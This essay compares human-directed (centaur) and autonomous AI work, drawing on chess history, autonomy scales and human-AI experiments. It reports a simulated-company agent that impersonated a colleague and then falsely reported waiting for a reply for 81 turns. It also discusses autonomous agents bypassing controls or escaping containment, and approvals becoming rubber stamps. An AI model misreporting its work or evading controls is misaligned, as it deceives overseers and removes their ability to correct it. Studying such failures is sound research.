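# From Human-AI Teams to AI That Acts on Its Own

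## Human-directed AI work and autonomous action: the basic distinction

People use artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. In centaur mode, a person and an AI share a task, and the person sets the goal, directs the work and checks the result. The name comes from chess, where it described a human player teamed with a chess engine. For example, a lawyer might ask a chatbot for three versions of a clause and rewrite the best one. In autonomous action, an AI chooses and carries out an action itself, and the action has effects outside the AI's own workspace before a person reviews it. Examples include a program that reads incoming invoices and pays them overnight, one that messages customers and one that steers a car. Much AI use falls between the two, and the same system can move from one mode to the other when its owner changes a setting.

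Writers also use the word "centaur" in other senses. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, reserve it for models that absorb human intuition while they learn, a closer merger than ordinary teamwork. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, contrasts the centaur, where the human is in control, with the "reverse centaur", where the AI drives the interaction.

### Models, agents and scaffolds

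A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. On its own, a large language model only takes in text and produces more text, which has no effect until a person or another program uses it.

An agent is an AI model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, uses a tool, sees the result and chooses again. The tool may be a web browser, a command line or a payment system. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call it the harness in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, and add that it also schedules checks and recovery from errors. The scaffold sets most of the agent's permissions. An agent can send an email only if its scaffold provides the necessary tools and accounts, however good the model is at writing emails.

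Reinforcement learning is one way to make a model better at such work. The model attempts tasks in a real or simulated training environment. A verifier, such as a program, another model or a person, checks whether each attempt succeeded. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely.

### Four questions

Where any use of AI falls between the two modes depends on who chooses the task (what to do next), who chooses the method, who checks the result, and whether the AI's work affects the world before that check. In pure centaur mode, a person chooses the task and the method, and checks the AI's work before it affects the world. An intervention is any point during the task at which a person corrects, redirects or takes over from the AI.

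The first two questions come from a field experiment by Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, which Fortune described in January 2026. They gave 244 consultants the same business problem and access to GPT-4, then analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges and found three styles of working. Centaurs, 14% of the group, decided both what to do and how to do it, and used the AI for selected subtasks. Cyborgs, 60%, decided what to do but let the AI shape much of how they did it, in a running dialogue. Self-automators, 27%, left both decisions to the AI. No one used the fourth possible style, in which the AI decides what to do and the person decides how.

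According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, one centaur asked for the formula for a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators pasted all the data into one or two prompts, and 44% of them accepted the output unchanged. Centaur mode as defined above is wider than the Fortune category because it also includes cyborgs, as long as they keep control of the aim and the final check. Self-automators are harder to classify. Their AI did not act autonomously, because nothing left the chat window until a consultant passed it on, but many of them checked the output only nominally.

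Scales for software agents divide the same distinction into finer levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation, the direct control of a machine from a distance. It adopts five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). Feng and colleagues name each level after the role left to the user and illustrate all five with the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

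1. As an operator, the user plans the research and does it, while the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on demand.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, splits the work with it and can take over any part.
3. As a consultant, the user gives preferences and asks for changes, but the agent does most of the work and there may be no way to take it over.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it hits a blocker, such as a missing password, or needs a signature for a consequential step.
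5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other influence.

The role names can be confusing because Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the human, while an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, uses its labels for the AI. In the older scale, an "AI as a consultant" waits for a human to call on it.

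Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must ask before every action, and even a weak agent that runs a calculator has high autonomy if nobody supervises it. This seems right, and it means a person may still be involved either because the AI cannot yet do the work alone or because somebody has decided not to let it. Feng and colleagues also propose a test for assigning an agent's autonomy level. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds user involvement one level at a time until the agent passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. This test measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than their own definition of autonomy allows.

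The five levels leave the fourth question open. An observer-level agent sealed inside a simulation can't harm anyone outside it, while an approver-level agent with access to a bank account can do a lot of damage if its owner required approval for logins but forgot to require it for transfers. The table below compares both schemes on all four questions. Its last column is an inference from the controls at each level.

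| Way of working | Who chooses the task | Who chooses the method | Who checks | Effects before the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Person | Person | Person | No |
| Cyborg | Person | Person and AI | Person, sometimes with the AI's help | No |
| Self-automator | AI, within a set assignment | AI | Person, lightly or not at all | No, but the check may be empty |
| Operator | User | User | User | No |
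| Collaborator | User and agent | User and agent | User | Possible in the agent's share |
| Consultant | Mostly the agent | Agent | User, when consulted | Possible between consultations |
| Approver | Agent | Agent | User, for flagged actions | Yes, for everything not flagged |
| Observer | Agent | Agent | Nobody in advance | Yes, unless sealed off |

### Augmentation and complementarity

Whether a person should stay involved depends partly on what the person adds. Let H be the performance of the person alone, A that of the AI alone and T that of the two together, on a measure where higher is better. Then:

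- Augmentation: T > H
- Complementarity: T > max(H, A)

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses the same two comparisons and calls the second one synergy. A human-AI pair can pass the first comparison and still fail the second. Suppose a person answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, an AI 85, and the two together 80. The AI has augmented the person, but the pair does worse than the AI alone, so anyone who cared only about correct answers would use the AI without the person. An experiment that doesn't measure the AI alone can't detect this.

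Neither inequality accounts for cost or responsibility. A human-AI pair may outperform both the person and the AI working alone, but by too little to justify paying for the person's time. A person who doesn't improve the average score may still be worth keeping to guard against a rare but ruinous failure.

### Why long unsupervised work is hard

A person who checks every step stops an error before the next step builds on it. Without that check, errors can accumulate. In the simplest model, a task has N steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, so the whole task succeeds with probability p^N. A 100-step task then succeeds about 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable.

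Turned around, the formula gives the length of task an agent can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s, which works out as ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of one half, 99% reliability allows about 69 steps and 99.9% about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point per step, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer. (The time horizon, a related measure, expresses the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it.)

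The formula assumes that steps are independent, that p stays constant and that no errors are corrected. Real agents break all three assumptions, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low.

The formula underestimates success when an agent can repair its mistakes. An agent that runs its code and sees an error message can fix the fault and still complete the task. Redundancy also improves reliability. If an agent makes three independent attempts at each step, each 99% reliable, and takes the majority answer, reliability per step rises to about 99.97%, and 100 steps succeed about 97% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) builds on this kind of reasoning by splitting a task into the smallest possible pieces and correcting errors along the way. Without correction, a million steps at 99.9999% reliability each would succeed only 37% of the time. Redundancy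 helps less if the attempts share a misunderstanding, since they will then agree on the wrong answer.

The formula can overestimate reliability when steps depend on each other. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues gave a model the knowledge and plan it needed, then inserted wrong outputs into the record of its earlier steps. The model's accuracy on later steps fell. Wang and colleagues also describe a run from a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for its remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Multiplying step reliabilities does not describe that failure well, because the agent acted from then on as if Alex had received the question.

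To show how much recovering from errors matters, Wang and colleagues use a model with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If contaminated runs never recover, about one run in ten has not failed after 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about six in ten have not failed. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they emphasize the importance of noticing errors, while the simple formula accounts only for avoiding them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reaches the compatible conclusion that independent compounding is a useful starting assumption but not a law, and that real runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

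Recovery is also limited because some actions cannot be undone, however well the agent reasons. A scaffold can restore an agent's files and memory to an earlier state, but it cannot unsend a message. So the fourth question, about effects before the check, matters for reliability as well as responsibility.

### When dropping the check pays

Suppose a person does a job for $100. An AI attempt costs $5, a perfect check of the result costs $20, and whenever the check finds a failure the person redoes the job for the full $100. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the expected cost with supervision is

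5 + 20 + (1 − p) × 100.

That comes to $75 at a 50% success rate and $35 at 90%. Supervised use costs less than the person working alone when the AI succeeds more than a quarter of the time, so centaur mode can save money long before the AI is reliable.

Without the check, the expected cost is 5 + (1 − p) × L, where L is the cost of a failure that nobody detects in time. Setting the two expressions against each other, unchecked use is cheaper only if

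L < 100 + 20/(1 − p).

| AI success rate | Cost with supervision | Unchecked use is cheaper if an undetected failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75 | $140 |
| 90% | $35 | $300 |
| 99% | $26 | $2,100 |

The second term in the formula is the cost of finding one failure. At 90% success, it takes an average of ten checks at $20 each, or $200, to find one bad result, which the person then spends $100 redoing. As the AI improves, each check is less likely to find a failure, so there is more reason to stop checking. Yet the threshold stays finite at any success rate below 100%, so checking is still worthwhile when a failure would cost enough. A wrong sentence in an internal memo may cost $50, which is too little to justify a check at any success rate. A wrong drug dose costs enough that the work should stay with the person at all three success rates in the table.

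Rare disasters can strengthen the case for checking the work, while imperfect checks weaken it. L is the average cost of an undetected failure, so rare disasters can dominate it. At 90% success, if 99 undetected failures in 100 cost nothing and the last costs $50,000, the average is $500, well over the $300 limit. Real checks also miss failures. If the reviewer catches only half of them, the limit at 90% success rises from $300 to $500, because the same $20 provides half the protection. This gives the owner of a poor check a reason to either improve it or abandon it.

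### The argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that fully autonomous agents should not be built, however high their success rate. They define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. They place these agents at the top of a five-level scale they propose, which ranks systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces output. At the next three levels, it picks between paths, then chooses tools, then decides whether to continue.

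The paper examines how benefits and risks change at each level of autonomy across fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and security. Some benefits grow with autonomy, such as helpfulness and, when the system is accurate, efficiency. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow too. At every level but the last, developers decide which code an agent can access, so they can block, for example, all communication with third parties. At the last level, an agent can write and run new code, which lets it act in ways no developer foresaw, including bypassing the controls themselves. The paper argues that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk. Its historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing separate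 warning systems.

How much this position rules out depends on what "beyond predefined constraints" means. Coding agents routinely write and run new code. If an agent does so inside a sealed workspace, and a person reviews the result before anyone uses it, the agent is not acting autonomously at all by the four questions.

The most serious objection to Mitchell and colleagues' position is that the human control they want to keep may be ineffective, and two of them have since supplied much of the evidence for this objection. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one prompt after another stop reading them. Long use of automation also erodes the skills that reviewers need. If developers then train agents on those approvals, they may reward plans that are easy to skim. Requiring human control can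 therefore produce approvals with little actual review. Feng and colleagues add that full autonomy may be justified when the material is so complex that a user's input makes the result worse, or when a closed environment contains the consequences. On this view, safety should come from containment, the ability to reverse actions and a proven record, with human attention saved for the few decisions that need it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a similar view of approvals but keeps human oversight. Because nobody can approve every action in a long chain, it recommends that whoever deploys an agent match oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action, and that developers use the agent's record to decide when it needs fewer approvals.

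Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw the opposite lesson from their evidence. They want better oversight, with planted errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, rotation between tasks, and reviewers who record their own judgment before seeing the agent's. The 1980 alarm gives them some support, because the people who caught it could compare it with independent evidence, which a user clicking "approve" on an agent's own summary does not have.

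The reply is strong enough to defeat a ban on every agent without human control, since a sealed or fully reversible setting removes most of the harm the ban is meant to prevent. It is much weaker for an agent that operates in the open world and can write code to get around its limits. Such an agent might undo its containment, and a long record of good behavior in ordinary conditions gives little information about how it will act when a mistake would be irreversible.

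## Chess: from human-engine teams to engines alone

Chess is the only activity that has gone from people working alone, through centaur mode, to machines that do better without human help. A chess engine is a program that searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions. For some years, a person with an engine could beat both the best people and the best engines, which is complementarity in the strict sense. That is no longer true. Players published their games and often described their methods, so it is fairly clear what the person contributed and how that contribution disappeared.

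### Advanced Chess and freestyle chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov tried a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player had a PC running a chess program. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he had beaten his opponent, Veselin Topalov, 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. The engines caught both players' tactical mistakes, so Kasparov's superior calculation no longer gave him an advantage, and strategy and new opening ideas decided the games. No engine played alone in León, though, so the match couldn't show whether the teams were better than their machines.

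Freestyle chess allowed that comparison because entrants could use any help they wanted or let an engine play on its own. The format began with a tournament of very fast games in August 2004 on Playchess, the server of the German company ChessBase. A larger tournament followed in June 2005, with an hour per player plus 15 seconds a move and a first prize of $10,000.

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the Freestyle Chess Tournament, playing as ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the field. On the standard rating scale, a player that far behind should score about one point in 300 games. In the final, they used three ordinary computers and won 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and engines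 of his own.

Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good process beats both a strong computer and a strong player with a worse process. One tournament is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Two years later, ZackS, the 2005 winner, placed 54th out of 112 (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). Either the process was easy to copy or luck had played a large part in 2005.

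Hydra, a chess machine in Abu Dhabi with purpose-built hardware, entered the 2005 Freestyle tournament in two versions, one with human help and one without. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) called their elimination the shock of the event. But operators' mistakes and program faults contributed to it, and the version with human help scored only half a point more than the other. Later the same month Hydra beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, by 5.5–0.5. Human help remained useful to engines for years after people could no longer beat them. By 2005 a top player alone had almost no chance against the best machine, but a modest player with an engine could still win a tournament in which that machine had failed.

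Arno Nickel's games against Hydra are better evidence of what a person could add. Nickel is a German grandmaster of correspondence chess, in which a game takes months and players may consult engines and databases. In a match that began in September 2004, he beat an earlier version of Hydra 2–0, and he later drew a third game against a stronger version. Three games are a small sample, but Nickel explained his results in an interview, ChessBase's *GM Arno Nickel* (2005). He said that Hydra's speed meant little in quiet positions, and that calculating more deeply did not help if the engine started from a wrong premise.

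Some players' skill at handling engines lasted. Anson Williams of England won the freestyle tournament after the one in which ZackS came 54th, and his four-person team, Intagrand, later topped a ranking of centaurs for events between 2010 and 2014. Such rankings compare centaurs only with each other, so they show that some teams used engines better than others did, but not how the same engines would have done alone.

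### What the person added, and how engines replaced it

People on human-engine teams contributed partly by choosing among engines. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Cramton and Stephen describe running different programs, mainly Shredder and Fritz, on separate machines. They usually settled on three or fewer candidate moves, divided the analysis between them and compared the engines' evaluations of each line. They also knew how each program tended to evaluate particular kinds of position. This works only while engines make different mistakes and a person can tell which engine is mistaken. As the programs improved, their disagreements became too subtle for a person to resolve.

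The person also directed the search. Engines of that period calculated to a limited depth and then scored the resulting position, largely by adding up the value of the pieces and various positional features. They missed anything decisive just beyond that depth, a weakness programmers call the horizon effect. A player who suspected something further on could enter the moves by hand and restart the search from there. ZackS also overruled their engines. In the decisive win over Dobrov, nearly every engine rated a quiet pawn move highest, but ZackS played a queen move because it forced Dobrov to misplace his queen before he could advance his central pawns.

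Faster hardware and better programs let engines search further ahead. Deep Blue searched about 12 half-moves ahead on average and Hydra about 18. By 2007 the engine Rybka, running on 32 processors, reached about 21. With each extra half-move, engines took over more of the analysis that a person had previously had to do.

People kept an advantage in long-range planning for longer, because plans could extend well past the depth an engine could search. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023), who had just won the 32nd world correspondence championship, gives examples from his own games. In one game, a standard book recommended castling, and engines of the time agreed because it left White a pawn ahead. But that ending was a draw, since Black could blockade the dark squares. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a different ending, which he won about 55 moves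 later. The engines couldn't calculate that far, but a person could choose the right plan by understanding which endings can be held.

Neural networks removed most of this advantage. An engine with a neural network scores a position using patterns learned from a very large number of other positions, so the score can reflect where the position is likely to lead without the engine searching that far ahead. Edwards thought humans had one remaining hope of beating engines, manoeuvring very slowly while the pawns stayed fixed. He tried this in the world championship final, with a four-step plan to lure one of his opponent's pawns down the board. The plan came to need more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He changed course, but the game still ended in a draw.

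The other large contribution was preparing openings. Stephen had tested the opening he used against Dobrov in hundreds of engine games, and ZackS were still following that preparation at move 16, with more time on their clock than they had started with. Edwards won a game in 2017 with a prepared move that at first seemed to lose a piece. Shared databases have since made such surprises rare. Edwards lists one that records the moves users play, another that stores the analysis their computers run, and a Chinese database that scores every opening move with a neural network. For endgames, tables now give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces.

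By then, the human player could do little except make mistakes. Edwards won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins was due to a clerical error.

### When the advantage ended

The date of the shift from human-engine teams to engines alone depends on how long the players had to think. Nickel noticed in 2005 that engines without human advice got into trouble in one-hour games, and he doubted that they would have in 15-minute games. The second tournament in the series, in spring 2006, had faster games. Four unaided engines reached the final, and a team built around Hydra won. The organisers then lengthened the games again to give people more time for analysis.

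By June 2007, an hour was no longer clearly enough time for people to improve on their engines' play. Nickel reported that about half the entrants in that month's qualifying event let their engines play automatically, and that five of the ten qualifiers were engines alone, so steering the engine did not visibly improve an entrant's chances. The 32-processor Rybka finished first, and none of the grandmasters qualified. The comparison is imperfect because some entrants had much better hardware than others, and Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, went on to win the final playing with an engine. Still, many players were already asking for longer games, mainly to give people a better chance. At a major freestyle event in 2017, an engine came first and the best human-engine team came third. That year, Kasparov said he was confident that a good operator with an engine could still beat the strongest machines.

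People kept a role in correspondence chess for longer, and its draw rates are the best available measure of whether they still contribute. If one player can still add something that the opponent's engine misses, some games should end in a win. ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015) put the draw rate at 80–90% and described the game as in crisis. Edwards wrote in 2023 that strong events regularly finished without a single win. By November 2025, players were discussing a scoring system that would split the points 3–1 in a drawn game if one side was ahead in material (ChessBase, *Not all draws are the same*).

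Sources disagree about what caused the draws. Edwards blames neural networks, and says that a person could still outdo the available tools two years before he wrote, which would put the end of the human advantage around 2021. A contributor to the TalkChess forum thread *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* disagrees. (NNUE is a kind of small neural network that engines use to score positions.) The contributor counted more than 14,000 games among nearly a thousand of the strongest players, found that over 95% were draws, and argued that the problem existed before neural networks arrived. The 2015 figures support this view at least in part. Edwards's only dated example of out-researching an opponent is also from 2017, earlier than his account suggests.

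Draw rates are also an imperfect measure of how much people added to their engines' play. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play well enough, and engines draw against each other even more often than top human players do, as The Spectator Australia (2022) observed. Once every player has an engine good enough to hold most positions, a person might still find slightly better moves without changing the results. The draws therefore show that the person's contribution stopped deciding games, which may have happened somewhat before that contribution reached zero.

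In games of about an hour, the advantage of adding a human to an engine was doubtful by 2007 and had probably gone by 2017. In correspondence chess, it survived in some cases until the late 2010s, perhaps until about 2020. If the centaur era began with the 1998 match in León, it lasted somewhere between ten and a little over twenty years.

### Is software in a centaur phase?

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared AI's progress in programming to its history in chess. Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026) reported his view that software engineering was in its "centaur phase", in which an engineer with an AI outperforms either one alone. He thought the phase might be "very brief", perhaps only a few years. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he also expected disruption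 to entry-level office work within a few years. Amodei's company sells coding agents, so he has an unusually good view of their progress but also a commercial interest in the forecast.

In May, Richard Marmorstein drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Software's Centaur Era* (2026). He points out that centaurs (human-engine teams) remained the strongest players for decades after Deep Blue's victory. He argues that software has not yet entered that era, because no coding agent has achieved the equivalent of beating Kasparov. A company can leave an excellent engineer alone with a long project and expect the product to improve, whereas the agents of May 2026 soon went off course without guidance. Even when agents can be left alone, he expects jobs to last as long as teams of people and agents outperform agents alone.

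This disagreement is partly about definitions. Amodei's phase begins when a person and an AI together beat either one alone, which can happen while the AI is still much weaker than the person. Marmorstein's begins when the AI overtakes the best person, so software could be in Amodei's phase but not yet in Marmorstein's. The substantive disagreement is about how long people will keep adding something. "Decades" is a generous estimate for chess, though it fits correspondence play, where a person could spend days on a move, better than hour-long games.

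Marmorstein is right that people can still be useful after an AI surpasses them, and the 2005 freestyle results are good evidence for this. But to keep their jobs, their contribution must also be worth their wages, and an employer who still needs some human help may keep one person where there used to be ten.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Chess has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole position. Once an engine has mastered part of the game, that part stays mastered. In most jobs, the customers, tools and regulations keep changing, and people know things that nobody has written down, so the centaur phase should last longer than it did in chess.

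A chess game also ends in a clear result, which developers can use to improve the engine and from which an entrant can learn fairly quickly whether interfering with the engine helps. The quality of a legal strategy or a software design may not be apparent for years. Slow feedback makes it harder to improve the AI, which again prolongs the phase. It also makes the end of the phase hard to notice, so an organisation might keep a reviewer who has stopped helping or remove one who still does. Programming is closer to chess than most office work is, because a computer can test much of the code, so Amodei's forecast is more plausible for software than for office work in general.

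Engines can play themselves without limit and learn from the games. Few jobs allow so much practice, which is another reason to expect slower progress in them than in chess. Investment is a reason to expect faster progress. Kasparov recalls that IBM shut Deep Blue down soon after its victory and that other chess projects lost their sponsors, so engines overtook centaurs with rather little investment. AI companies, by contrast, are concentrating their efforts on software, which accounts for nearly half of all AI agent activity, according to an Anthropic report cited by Axios.

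Failure in chess does little harm. The operator of the 32-processor Rybka had also entered the previous tournament's final, where program bugs and lost connections ruined the first day and he came second from last. He lost some pride and a chance at prize money, and was free to let the engine play on its own again a few months later. A hospital or a bank can't experiment like that, so the need to guard against rare failures will probably keep people involved there for longer. Where mistakes do little harm, the handover may come earlier than it did in chess, because a tournament player wants the best possible move, while a business will often accept slightly worse work at a much lower price.

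Chess players also kept an audience after engines stopped benefiting from their help. In *Deep Blue*, Pal (2026) notes that people still build reputations by beating other people. Few software developers can expect the same, Pal adds, because people value software mainly for what it does.

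## Experiments that compare a person, an AI and the two together

Freestyle chess tournaments showed roughly when people stopped helping, because some engines played in them alone. In most other work, researchers have to run experiments that measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the pair did better than the person alone (augmentation) but not better than both the person alone and the AI alone (complementarity), because it did worse than whichever of the two was better.

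The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference to Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The pair beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, with an average effect of 0.46, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

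Pairs showed a loss on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), and a gain on creative tasks, where they produce something open-ended such as a text or an image (+0.19). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that part of creative work naturally suits the AI, since a person can supply the idea and leave the routine filling-in to the machine. The creative gain is uncertain because it comes from only 34 results and is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

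Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, not chatbots. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents find newer experiments that all used generative AI and extract their results. By late October 2026, the collection held 1,955 results from 420 papers. Almost none of them overlap with the earlier set, but the averages are similar.

| Comparison (Hedges' g) | Experiments from 2020–2023 | Generative AI, as of October 2026 |
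|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Only 171 of the 1,955 newer results come from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so the rest, more than nine in ten, can't show whether a pair did worse than its AI. The shortfall of 0.35 shrinks to 0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues exclude outlying experiments. Some of the remainder may be an artefact, because picking the better performer after seeing the scores favours whichever was lucky. That bias should be small when one side is clearly stronger, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result.

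### Why a pair can do worse than its AI

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave input and the person made the final decision. The result in these systems depends on how well the person judges whether to use the AI's answer or their own.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, and their errors are independent. Their answers to a large set of questions then divide like this:

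| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 63% | 7% |
| **Person wrong** | 27% | 3% |

Assume that the pair succeeds when both are right and fails when both are wrong. Everything else depends on what the person does in the remaining 34% of cases. Let a be the share of the 27% in which the person accepts the AI's correct answer, and b the share of the 7% in which the person rightly insists. The pair's success rate, in percent, is

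63 + 27a + 7b.

The pair beats the AI's 90% when 27(1 − a) < 7b, that is, when the person loses less by rejecting good advice than they gain by rejecting bad advice. If the person keeps their own answer in half of the 7% of cases where only they are right, they gain 3.5 points. They must then lose fewer than 3.5 of the 27 points on which only the AI is right, which means accepting the AI's answer in more than 87% of those cases. A person who accepts it in 80% of them has fairly good judgment, but the pair then scores about 88%, which is worse than the AI alone.

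The condition becomes much harder to meet as the AI improves. At 99% accuracy, the AI is right and the person wrong in 29.7% of cases, while the reverse is true in only 0.7%. A person who keeps their correct answer in half of that 0.7% must accept the AI's answer in almost 99% of the cases where only the AI is right. The condition is also harder to meet when the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If the 90% AI's errors fall on hard questions, of which the person can answer only 30%, the person can correct the AI in 3% of cases instead of 7%, and the required acceptance rate rises from 87% to more than 93%.

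Two experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%, which was better than either alone. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, exactly one of them would have been right on about 48% of the reviews and 36% of the bird images. To reach the pairs' scores, people would have had to pick the right answer in about 60% of those reviews and 86% of those bird images. Always siding with the AI on those reviews would have been right 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust advice about it.

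An organisation can avoid the problem by splitting the work so that nobody has to choose between two complete answers. Only three of the 106 early experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In the newer collection, pairs that divided the work did better both against the person alone and against the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments, because studies that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

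### Conversation and one-way advice

The calculation above assumes that the person chooses between two finished answers. In a conversation, the person can also point out a misreading or supply a missing step, and the pair may reach an answer that neither had at the start.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found evidence that this happens. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two models. People alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o, the stronger model, got 71% alone, and people working with it scored higher still. The weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, got only 39% alone but still improved people's results. People improved even on questions that their AI could not solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

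Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation and an explanation but couldn't reply. The gains came almost entirely from people deferring to the AI when it was right. These gains were only 21–38% of what people would have achieved by choosing perfectly between their own answer and the AI's. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

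However, conversation does not guarantee complementarity. The experiments in *AutoAnalysis* all used generative AI, and their average is still negative. People in Riedl and Weidmann's data also had unusually good chances to contribute. The AI was right on 71% of questions and the person on 55.5%, so if their errors were independent, only the person would be right on about 16%. That is more than twice the share in the 90% example, and it would be smaller with a stronger model.

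Some people are also much better than others at working with AI, and they are not always the people who do best alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimated the two abilities separately and found that at least 38% of the variation in how well people work with AI could not be predicted from how well they work alone. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew benefited more from using it, but did no better without it. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), a small pilot study, found a similar pattern. It sorted participants who used AI into "automators", "validators" and "cyborgs", and the validators did worse than the AI alone and even worse than people without AI. Perspective-taking, curiosity and intellectual humility were associated with success, while general cognitive ability predicted only how well people forecast alone. The study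 measured working styles instead of assigning them, so the validators' style may not have caused their poor results.

When an AI does most of the work, it has to judge when the person can help. In the maze experiment of *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), models that were better at navigating alone were also more selective about involving a human partner, though the experiment covered only four models and a few people. In *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (2026), Emami, Willard and colleagues gave a research agent running on GPT-5-mini a tool for asking its user questions and encouraged the agent to use it. The agent asked only one question across ten research tasks. When a critical resource was missing, it tended to make an assumption and carry on. When they instructed it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and its score fell from 0.39 to 0.24.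 Every reply was an automatic message to continue, so the fall shows the effect of interruptions without useful answers. It doesn't show how much a knowledgeable user would help.

### Medical diagnosis

Diagnosis suits these comparisons because cases often have a known answer and the people involved are highly trained. The best-known example of a strong AI that barely helped its users also comes from diagnosis.

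Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to two groups in late 2023. Both groups could use their normal references, such as medical databases and Google, and one group could also use GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the whole response without knowing which group it came from.

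Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who used it gained little of its advantage.

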